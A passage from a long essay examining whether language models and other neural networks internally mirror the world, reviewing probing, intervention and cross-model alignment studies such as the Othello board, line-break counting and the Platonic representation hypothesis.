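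This contradicts the strongest reading of Brooks's claim, which is that a robot never needs to consult anything but its present surroundings. But a single bit of memory, 0 for the third floor and 1 for the fourth, would be enough, and that bit tracks the floor without mirroring anything about its layout. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues comes closer to showing that the agent has a map. It shows that an outsider could decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory. But it assumes that the memory already contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of goals designed to test those probabilities, so most of the result comes from the assumption.

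A follower of Brooks could also have the robot make a chalk mark outside the lift on the fourth floor. The two landings would then look different, so the robot wouldn't need the bit. This works only if the robot has already made the mark and can see it. From its basement charging bay, the robot couldn't use the mark to decide which floor's parcels to load first.

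## Colours, places and board games inside language models

The theorems about competent agents don't settle whether a system's internal states mirror its environment. Researchers can investigate this directly in artificial neural networks, because they can record every activation and change any of them. Inside language models, they have found patterns that match the similarities between colours, the positions of cities and the state of a game board.

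A pattern inside a network can match the world without doing anything for the network, as with the imaginary place cells whose colours formed a map of the rat's enclosure. Williams therefore adds two tests, which draw on Shea's account of exploited correspondences. Causal sensitivity requires the network's later processing to depend on the relation among its internal states. Success relevance requires the network's success at its task to depend on how closely that relation matches a structure in the world.

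Harding's 2023 criteria are similar but concern information instead of structure. For Harding, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. A researcher tests for use by altering the state and checking whether the network performs worse. Harding lets the researcher choose the task, whereas Williams uses the network's training to determine what counts as success.

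### What a probe can read

In an early study from 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). They compared the resulting activations with the colours' coordinates in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The correspondence was modest but statistically significant under both methods they used to measure it.

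Gurnee and Tegmark looked for maps and timelines in 2023. They gave models of the Llama-2 family the names of places and historical figures, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They scored the probes on names left out of the probes' training, using

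*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the probe's prediction and *ȳ* the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The Llama-2 probes scored between 0.88 and 0.91 for coordinates and between 0.79 and 0.84 for years of death. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had "the basic ingredients of a world model".

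Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures from their data, but replaced the activations with static vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words tend to occur near a given word. No network processes the name, so a probe that succeeds on static vectors can't be reading the results of any such processing. Some of the static vectors belonged to words. Others belonged to Wikipedia articles, which removes any confusion between people or places with the same name. These are the results for names that had both kinds of vector:

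| What the probe reads | *R*² for latitude and longitude | Typical error | *R*² for year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

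Barenholtz also found that the vectors for eastern place names were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", while the vectors for western place names were closer to those for the names of American universities. A probe can combine many such words into a fair estimate of longitude, though none of them specifies a longitude by itself.

A probe can also get a high *R*² without locating places accurately within their countries. Knowing only each place's country, and guessing the average position of that country's places, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions and the true latitudes was only 0.36. Barenholtz then trained probes on all but one continent and tested them on the continent left out. For every kind of vector, the overall *R*² was below zero. If the activations had a single latitude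 axis that worked everywhere, a probe should have learned it from the other continents.

Llama-2-7B still located places much more precisely than the static vectors did, even though it had to infer which place a name referred to and the article vectors already included that information. Larger models may also do better. But the probes' success does not by itself show whether a model contains a map of the world or a detailed record of which words occur together.

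### How word counts can produce a map

Williams thinks the main alternative to the claim that language models represent the world is that they represent this record of words. Their activations may correspond to the statistics of language, which themselves correspond to the world. If a network exploits only the correspondence with the statistics, its correspondence with the world is a side effect.

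Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how this could happen. They start with a measure of how strongly two words are associated:

*M*(*i*, *j*) ≈ log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))]

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are their separate probabilities. *M* is positive when the words occur together more often than by chance. It has the same form as Scarantino's measure of the information a signal carries, with one word as the signal and the other as the condition. Common methods for producing static vectors choose them so that multiplying two words' vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives approximately *M*.

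The names of the months then form a circle for the following reasons:

1. Suppose the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that March is as strongly associated with April as October is with November. In a table of the twelve months' associations, each row is then the row above shifted along by one place.
2. A table with this pattern can always be broken down into waves that repeat a whole number of times a year.
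3. If the association fades smoothly as the gap between the months grows, the largest waves are those that repeat once a year. The two main coordinates of month *t* are therefore *a* cos(2π*t*/12) and *a* sin(2π*t*/12), which trace out a circle.

On this circle, the dot product of two months' vectors is *a*² cos(2π*g*/12), where *g* is the gap between them in months. It is 0.87*a*² for neighbouring months, 0 for months three apart and −*a*² for months six apart. So the geometry reproduces a pattern of association that depends only on the gap.

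Historical years don't repeat, so the same reasoning implies that they lie on an open curve instead of a circle. For places, it implies waves that vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can approximate latitude or longitude by adding a few of these together. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in static vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

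The shapes don't depend only on how the words that form them occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues took a table of associations among 25,000 words and removed every association between one month and another. The months' vectors, each made of 1,000 numbers, still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May because the word has other meanings.) The associations with other words were enough to recover the order, since "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August.

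This derivation makes the rival explanation much more plausible, but the vectors still depend on the world. The time of year affects what people write about, which affects the word counts, which shape the vectors. This is the distance problem again, because the vectors could represent either the word counts, which are the nearer cause, or the time of year, which is the more distant one.

A model may also leave a readable shape unused in a task that seems to call for it. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), earlier work found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is four months after June?" by treating June as 6 and adding 4, rather than by moving four places round a circle of twelve. It does this in much the same way as ordinary addition, using patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A shape can also form well before a model can use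 it. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2-7B, the geometry of numbers and months formed long before the model could step from one number or month to the next.

### Changing the vectors

Testing causal sensitivity requires intervention. In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read coordinates from two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then moved the activations for a city along the directions the probes had found, either towards the values for the city's true position or away from them. Moving them away made the models significantly worse at completing sentences of the form "*city* is located in the country of". Moving them closer helped, but the effect was much smaller, perhaps because the models were already near their best performance.

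Later processing therefore depended on activity along those directions. But the sentences required only the country. If the directions mostly sort places by country, as they seem to in Llama-2-7B, the damage could come from disrupting that sorting rather than distorting a finer map.

Williams also points out that intervening on one state doesn't show that a network is sensitive to relations between states. For example, Meng and colleagues traced the effects of particular activations in 2022. Their results are evidence that a network uses those activations, but not that it uses the distances or directions between them.

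One candidate for such a relation dates from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers could discover this pattern in the vectors' positions whether or not the network ever performed the calculation.

In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found evidence that some language models perform calculations of this kind. They gave a model the example that the capital of France is Paris and asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, and its answer changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers extracted this vector and added it while the model processed other prompts. It moved the model's answer from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu".

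The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it only moved the capital up the model's ranking of possible answers. The method worked more often for some other relations, such as turning a verb into its past tense. Even so, adding the same vector had a similar effect for many countries, which is the kind of systematic sensitivity Shea requires. It is less clear whether the vector corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital or to the relation between the words for them in text.

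### The Othello board

Board games make it easier to specify the structure a network might mirror. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on who owns each disc, and one move can change the owner of many discs.

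*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model that learned to produce legal Othello moves from written sequences of moves, without ever being given the state of the board. The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear ones, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were highly accurate.

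A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white, so a black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. To recover the colour, a probe would have to read the same activity one way on odd-numbered moves and the opposite way on even-numbered ones. A linear probe can't do this because it only adds up fixed multiples of activations. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked well.

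The code suits the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes, the rules for a legal move only require distinguishing the player's own discs from the opponent's, and the network in effect plays both sides in turn. Like the delivery robot's slot for "the door in front of me", "mine" picks something out by its relation to whoever is acting. The episode shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a structure is absent, because the researchers may have tested for the wrong description of it.

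The network uses this record of the board to predict moves. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe how changing the recorded owner of a disc, by simple arithmetic on the activations, changes the moves the network predicts. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the research to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they too learned the layout of the board.

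There is a good case that the Othello network passes both of Williams's tests. Its predictions depend on its record of the board, and since the board determines which moves are legal, an inaccurate record should lead to illegal moves. But Othello is a very favourable example, because the moves completely determine the position and the training games need never have been played on a physical board. A network that mirrors the board has inferred something implicit in its input, but it hasn't had to represent anything of which the input could be an inaccurate record.

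### Counting characters along a curve

Researchers have traced how a model uses a structure in most detail for a more mundane task, predicting line breaks. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts their text must also predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model's input is a list of numbers standing for tokens, which does not show how many characters each token contains.

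In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide. The current line has 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum", followed by a full stop. The space, the word and the full stop take ten characters and only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", it would fit on the current line.

Attention heads in the network's first two layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the last line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough count of the tokens in the line so far. In effect, the head multiplies that count by four, the average number of characters in a token, and then corrects the result if recent tokens were unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93 per cent of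 the variation in the true character count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over many texts. The 150 points lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. Each part of the curve has a different pattern of activity, with one appearing at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65, much as each place cell fires in one part of a rat's enclosure.

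The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart or the largest counts would require enormous activations. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions. The curve also shows how a successful probe can mislead, because a linear probe predicts the count with an *R*² of 0.985 even though the network doesn't store the count along a single line.

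At each line break, the network also stores the width of the line that has just ended, on a second curve like the one for the count. At first, the vector for a count of 42 has little in common with the vector for a width of 50. Even the best-matched counts and widths have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Certain attention heads compare the count with the width by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a width slightly larger than itself. These heads therefore attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. The same rotation works for lines of any width.

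A single attention head can't accurately measure the space remaining on a line. One head's output, for example, is about the same when 5 characters remain as when 17 do. The network adds the outputs of several heads with different rotations, and the sum distinguishes all the relevant distances from the end of the line.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the predicted next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

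Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering the model's internal states. Deleting the six dimensions that contain the count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. Deleting six random dimensions did little harm to either. When they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the vector for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

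They also found a way to make the mechanism fail. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a place to start counting from. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminium without changing the length of the line, some counting heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The failure looks like misrepresentation, because the network predicts wrongly by applying a usually helpful cue where it doesn't belong.

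The mechanism also satisfies Shea's condition that the relation between two vehicles represent a relation between the things they stand for. One vector stands for the count and another for the width, and the distance between them along the curves corresponds to the width minus the count. The rotated heads respond to that relation in the same way wherever it occurs. However, both quantities are properties of text, so the mechanism doesn't show that a language model represents anything beyond text.

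### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's accurate predictions show that it has learned the structure behind the data. They trained a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, on simulated orbits from many solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in systems that were not in its training data.

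According to Newton, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been calculating orbits from forces, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to report the forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of examples whose correct outputs were force vectors, but it predicted other forces poorly. The formulas that best summarised its predictions did not resemble Newton's law, and they differed between sets of solar systems.

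Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They labelled each board position 0 or 1 at random, trained networks further on a few labelled sequences of moves, and looked at how they labelled others. A network that generalises from the board should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same position, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different positions. The networks tended instead to group positions that allowed the same next moves.

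This result is compatible with the evidence from probes. A network could compute the board position in its middle layers, use it to find the legal moves, and pass little else to its final layers, from which the new labels would have to be predicted. But the result does show that a network can use a structure for one task without using it to learn another.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with planets to how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. The original network divided each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and gave each a random starting vector. The network therefore had to learn which positions were close together, and it never learned this well. A probe recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't calculate forces that depend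 on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions it could use. With a long record of past positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, which is how Johannes Kepler described planetary motion before Newton. With a short one, it developed an internal representation of forces. Newton's laws are well suited to this, because over a short interval Δ*t* the next position depends on only the last two:

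**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*) Δ*t*² / |**r**(*t*)|³

Here **r** is the planet's position relative to its sun, and *GM* measures the strength of the sun's gravity. The last term is the effect of the force.

Transformers can therefore learn Newtonian structure, but predicting orbits doesn't require it. Planets do move in ellipses, so the network that fits ellipses captures the shape of their orbits, but it doesn't represent what causes them. Accurate prediction is evidence that a network has found some structure that works for its task, but researchers need further evidence to identify that structure.

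### Separating the world from the words

The same uncertainty affects cities and colours. Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a language model exploits a match with the world or only a match with word statistics. It needs cases in which the two come apart. In ordinary text, for example, "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". The experiment has three parts:

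1. Researchers adjust the geometry of one layer so that it matches the real relation between countries and capitals more closely.
2. Separately, they adjust it so that it matches the statistical relation between the words more closely.
3. They compare how much each change improves the network's performance, and repeat the comparison at other layers.

If the first change helps more at some layer, the network probably exploits a correspondence with the world at that layer. The right measure of performance depends on the network's training. For a network trained only to predict text, success means giving high probability to the words likely to come next, even if they make a false statement.

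Such a network could still benefit from a match with the real capitals. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might first find the right capital and then adjust its answer to suit the writer. Or it might go straight from "Australia" to whichever city usually follows. Chen and colleagues can't tell from their experiment which of these happens, because they altered only the match with real coordinates and judged only whether the answers were true.

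Todd and colleagues' study of line breaks is closer to Williams's design in one respect, because it deliberately tightens a correspondence. They found a helix in Llama-3.1-8B like the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but noisier. They then trained the network to bring this curve closer to a perfect helix, without giving it the correct positions of the line breaks. The average error in its predicted breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training the same kind of adjustment to bring the activations for month arithmetic closer to their ideal pattern raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent.

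A second experiment weakens this evidence of success relevance. Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original network, and the error fell only from 13.5 characters to 12.9. For months, copying the improved pattern raised accuracy by one percentage point. Conversely, training the network on the correct line breaks reduced the error further, to 4.6 characters, but hardly changed how well the curve fitted a helix. The training that improved the match must therefore have changed other things as well, and those changes account for most of the improvement.

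Williams's experiment would face the same difficulty. If researchers used further training to make a match closer, they couldn't attribute the whole improvement to the closer match. If they altered only the geometry they had in mind, they might miss other activations that carry the same information. Todd and colleagues also had no rival structure to compare with the helix, since the number of characters in a line is itself a fact about the text.

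The experimenter must also decide which statistics to count as the rival. Simple counts of neighbouring words may favour Sydney, but a fuller record would include how often "Canberra" follows "the capital of Australia is". Barenholtz suggests another way to find cases where the statistics and the world differ, which is to test probes on items whose location or date isn't what their names and associated words would suggest. Such cases become rarer as the statistics get richer, and where the structure of the statistics agrees exactly with that of the world, any change that brings a model's internal states closer to one also brings them closer to the other.

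## Do different networks converge on one structure?

We can test whether a network's internal geometry reflects more than word statistics by comparing it with a network that has never processed a word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks become more alike as they improve, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, and suggests that they are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the world, and a network that learns from enough of them supposedly recovers what the world is like.

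If this is right, agreement between networks is evidence that their states correspond to the world. Such agreement might also make the non-uniqueness of structural matches less serious in practice, provided the shared structure is irregular enough to match up in only one way.

### Comparing two activation spaces

As in representational similarity analysis, researchers compare relations within each network instead of matching individual units. Huh and colleagues describe each network by its kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of inputs:

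*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's vector for input *x*, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product (the sum of the products of matching components). If every vector has length 1, the entry is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. To compare an image network with a text network, researchers give the image network a set of pictures and the text network the captions of those pictures.

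Suppose each network has only two units and all its vectors have length 1, so that a vector is just a direction.

| | Direction in image network | Nearest neighbour | Direction in text network | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0° | Cat | 220° | Cat |
| Cat | 20° | Dog | 200° | Dog |
| Horse | 50° | Cat | 250° | Car |
| Car | 110° | Van | 270° | Horse |
| Van | 120° | Car | 300° | Car |

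Huh and colleagues mainly use mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the share of an item's *k* nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all items. With *k* = 1, the dog, the cat and the van each have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

Another common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the whole table. It subtracts each network's average vector from its vectors and recalculates the kernels. It then multiplies the kernels' matching entries, adds up the results and scales the total so that a perfect match scores 1. The CKA here is 0.88 because both networks have animals at one end and vehicles at the other, and the horse's change of neighbour has little effect on this arrangement. Both scores need a baseline for comparison. Shuffling the captions at random gives an average of 0.25 for neighbour overlap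 and 0.28 for CKA.

### From agreement to a shared reality

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They then used pictures and captions from Wikipedia to compare vision networks with language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more each item's nearest neighbours in that model overlapped with its neighbours in the vision networks. But the overlap reached only 0.16, so the networks shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours, although chance would give only about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects poor agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

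They suggest several reasons why networks might become more alike. For example, there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few, and training tends to favour simple solutions. To explain why the networks would converge on a model of reality in particular, they give a mathematical argument about an idealised world:

1. The world is a sequence of events. Each kind of event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two kinds share either.
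2. Two pictures therefore occur close together exactly as often as the two events do, and so do the two captions.
3. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data, the kernel entry for two observations approaches the measure of association that explains the circle of months, plus a constant.
4. An image network and a text network of this kind therefore end up with the same kernel, apart from the constant.

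Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the first step is false of the real world. A caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They did find that networks agreed more when captions were more detailed, as expected from the argument. But even in the idealised world, the networks share only a record of which events occur together. Like the network that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, they could get this record right without representing what causes the events.

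The argument works quite well for colours. Huh and colleagues measured which colours occur near one another in small photographs and used these associations to arrange the colours in space. The result roughly matched both the arrangement in language models and CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception.

### Scores that grow with the network

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. If two networks with *d* units each produce independent random noise on *n* inputs, their expected CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096. The expected overlap between their sets of *k* nearest neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1), which does not depend on width.

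The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Networks with 32 and 24 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 50.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs to one network, so that each picture has the wrong caption, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They do this many times to find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

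*s*_cal = max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ))

so a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. As language models became more able, they shared more neighbours with vision models, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. This narrows Huh and colleagues' conclusion more than it undermines their data, since their main measure was neighbour overlap.

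### Stronger and weaker kinds of agreement

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies partly disagree because they test different things. They call one test of agreement stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest requires two networks to agree on all the distances between items. Weaker tests require agreement on the order of all the distances, on how each item ranks the others by closeness, or only on each item's *k* nearest neighbours.

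The tests form a lattice rather than a single ranking. Any two have a weakest test that is stronger than both and a strongest test that is weaker than both. For example, one test compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items, and another compares neighbours. Two networks can match on one without matching on the other, so neither test is stronger than the other. Huh and colleagues' claim corresponds to the strongest test in the lattice, but their evidence comes from tests that are among the weakest.

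Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration shows that global convergence is absent. When researchers take the best score over all layers, the threshold can rise as models grow. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. But when they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

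They give a similar explanation for another study's finding that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of pictures. The ten nearest neighbours of a photograph are the closest 1 per cent of a set of 1,000, but the closest 0.01 per cent of a set of 100,000. In the larger set, all ten might be photographs of brown dogs on grass, which captions hardly distinguish. With some types of model, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours, *k*, grew in proportion to the set.

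### What a single caption leaves out

All these comparisons have a problem that makes networks seem less alike than they are. People describing the same photograph mention different things, so a language model's vector for a caption depends partly on the writer's choices. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates the two influences by using several captions for each picture. If the writers' deviations are independent, then

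observed CKA = CKA\* × *A*_image × *A*_text

where CKA\* is the agreement between the networks' average vectors for each scene, and each *A* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how reliable a single picture or caption is. For photographs, *A*_image is 1, because every vision network receives the same file.

The table shows how closely three language models agreed with DINOv2-g, a vision network trained without text, on 3,200 photographs:

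| Language model | One caption | Average of five captions | CKA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.618 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.549 | 0.642 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.622 | 0.650 |

MiniLM-L6 is more than 300 times smaller than the other two, but it learned to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. It scores highest of the three when only one caption is used because the wording affects it less, and the correction removes its lead over Pythia. In a test on video clips, Kutlu used two captions per clip to predict the agreement for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, with a mean error of at most 0.004. CKA\* still measures agreement with what people typically write about a scene, not with the scene itself.

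Before the correction, larger Pythia models agreed less with DINOv2-g than smaller ones when each picture had one caption, mainly because they were more sensitive to wording. After it, agreement rose slightly with size on photographs, from 0.655 to 0.672, and stayed flat on video clips.

Kutlu's estimates correct for the bias that comes from width and use one layer per model, chosen on separate pictures. The corrected scores are therefore good evidence that some vision and language models share a lot of global structure, even if larger models don't share more of it. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, distinguish the claim that models share structure from the claim that they share more as they get larger, and defend only the first.

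Networks that learn from the same kind of data can still differ greatly. DINOv2-g's agreement with masked autoencoders, which are also vision networks and learn to fill in missing parts of pictures, was about 0.12. Its agreement with Pythia-6.9B, which learned only from text, was over five times higher.

### Matching without knowing the pairs

In the comparisons so far, the researchers knew which caption belonged to which picture. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether structure alone could reveal the pairs. They averaged a vision network's vectors for each category of picture and a language model's vectors for each category's name. They then looked for the pairing π that minimised

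Σ (*d*_image(*i*, *j*) − *d*_text(π(*i*), π(*j*)))²

over all pairs of categories, where *d* is the distance between two vectors.

This depends on irregularity. Suppose three parcels weigh 1, 2 and 6 kilograms. Matching the set to itself with the lightest and heaviest swapped gives a total of 18, while the correct matching gives 0. If the parcels weigh 1, 2 and 3.1 kilograms, the swap gives only 0.02, so slightly inaccurate distances could make the wrong matching look better than the right one.

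Ten categories of picture can be paired with ten names in 3,628,800 ways. Schnaus and colleagues checked them all and correctly matched up to 80 per cent of the categories on one set of pictures and 100 per cent on another, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Accuracy fell in tests with more categories. For these larger tests, they also used the true pairs to select categories that the two networks represented similarly, so the results show that some sets can be matched but don't establish whether a typical set can be.

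The match can also come from simple features. Even raw pixels matched the right captions better than they matched shuffled ones, perhaps because photographs of animals often have green backgrounds.

Text networks are easier to match with one another. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program called vec2vec to translate vectors from one text network into another's activation space. They used a million passages for each network, with no passage shared between the two sets. A second program is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and vec2vec is trained to produce translations that it can't distinguish. vec2vec is also trained to preserve the kernel and to roughly recover the original vector when translating it there and back.

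The tests covered 20 combinations of networks. Out of 8,192 candidates, the correct vector was the closest to the translated one 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the combination. Without translation, matching vectors between networks of different designs was no better than chance. Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of data. For one pair of networks, it was 1 per cent with 10,000 vectors from the first network and 81 per cent with 50,000.

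The method is less dependable than these figures suggest. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent depending on the networks. It ranged from 0 to 72 per cent for translations to and from CLIP, a network trained on both text and images.

These results show that symmetry is often a minor problem in practice. English passages vary in so many ways that the right matching between two text networks can be much better than the alternatives. The results don't answer Newman's objection, because the researchers chose the relation on each side, closeness between vectors, before looking for a match.

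Symmetry remains a problem for small or regular sets. Schnaus and colleagues warn that several matchings of pictures and words may fit equally well. Twelve evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel can be rotated or reflected onto themselves in 24 ways, so the similarities among the hues alone could not show which one was red. Differences in lightness help, since the strongest yellow is much lighter than the strongest blue. But Huh and colleagues knew the name of each colour when they compared people's colour similarities with a model's, so the agreement they found doesn't show that the colours could have been matched correctly without the names.

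A few known pairs can make the rest much easier to find. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulated learner that had to match two new words to two new pictures by comparing them with concepts it already knew. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90 per cent with 83.

### What the agreement is about

Ramidi and Scharp think networks share structure but reject the Platonic explanation. "Dragon" has almost the same place in an English model as in a Portuguese one, near the words for serpents and monsters, but there are no dragons for the models to converge on. Other descriptions depend on human conventions. For example, calling a 10 °C day twice as hot as a 5 °C day depends on the Celsius scale, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 41 degrees.

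In their view, the structure comes from people. Things that occur together in human experience tend to occur together in what people write and photograph, and networks learn these patterns. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that this could solve the problem of grounding, because a model's words would have meaning if they co-occurred in the right patterns and those patterns had the right causes. Alignment could also extend meaning to new cases. A system that knew what its camera images showed could match them with the vectors of an unfamiliar language and learn a word for something it had never seen.

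This proposal explains reference mainly through causes. The system with a camera can learn what words refer to only if its images are already about things, so alignment would pass reference on without explaining where it came from. Two representations can also agree while representing different things, as the plans of two floors with the same layout do.

Landau and Keren argue that agreement between networks does not determine what their states represent, because it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. If two networks both respond to a fox in poor light as they do to a dog, they will agree whether both have mistaken the fox for a dog or both represent *dog or fox in poor light*. Landau and Keren think the evidence so far fits the weaker conclusion that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

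To support the stronger claim, they say, researchers would have to identify the vehicles in each network, trace their effects on later processing and explain how they contribute to success and failure. Landau and Keren doubt that it makes sense to assess content without reference to a task. If a network that steers a robot and one that completes sentences arranged their vectors for doors in the same way, the arrangement might represent doors in the robot's network but only patterns of words in the other.

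## Can a system trained on text mean things in the world?

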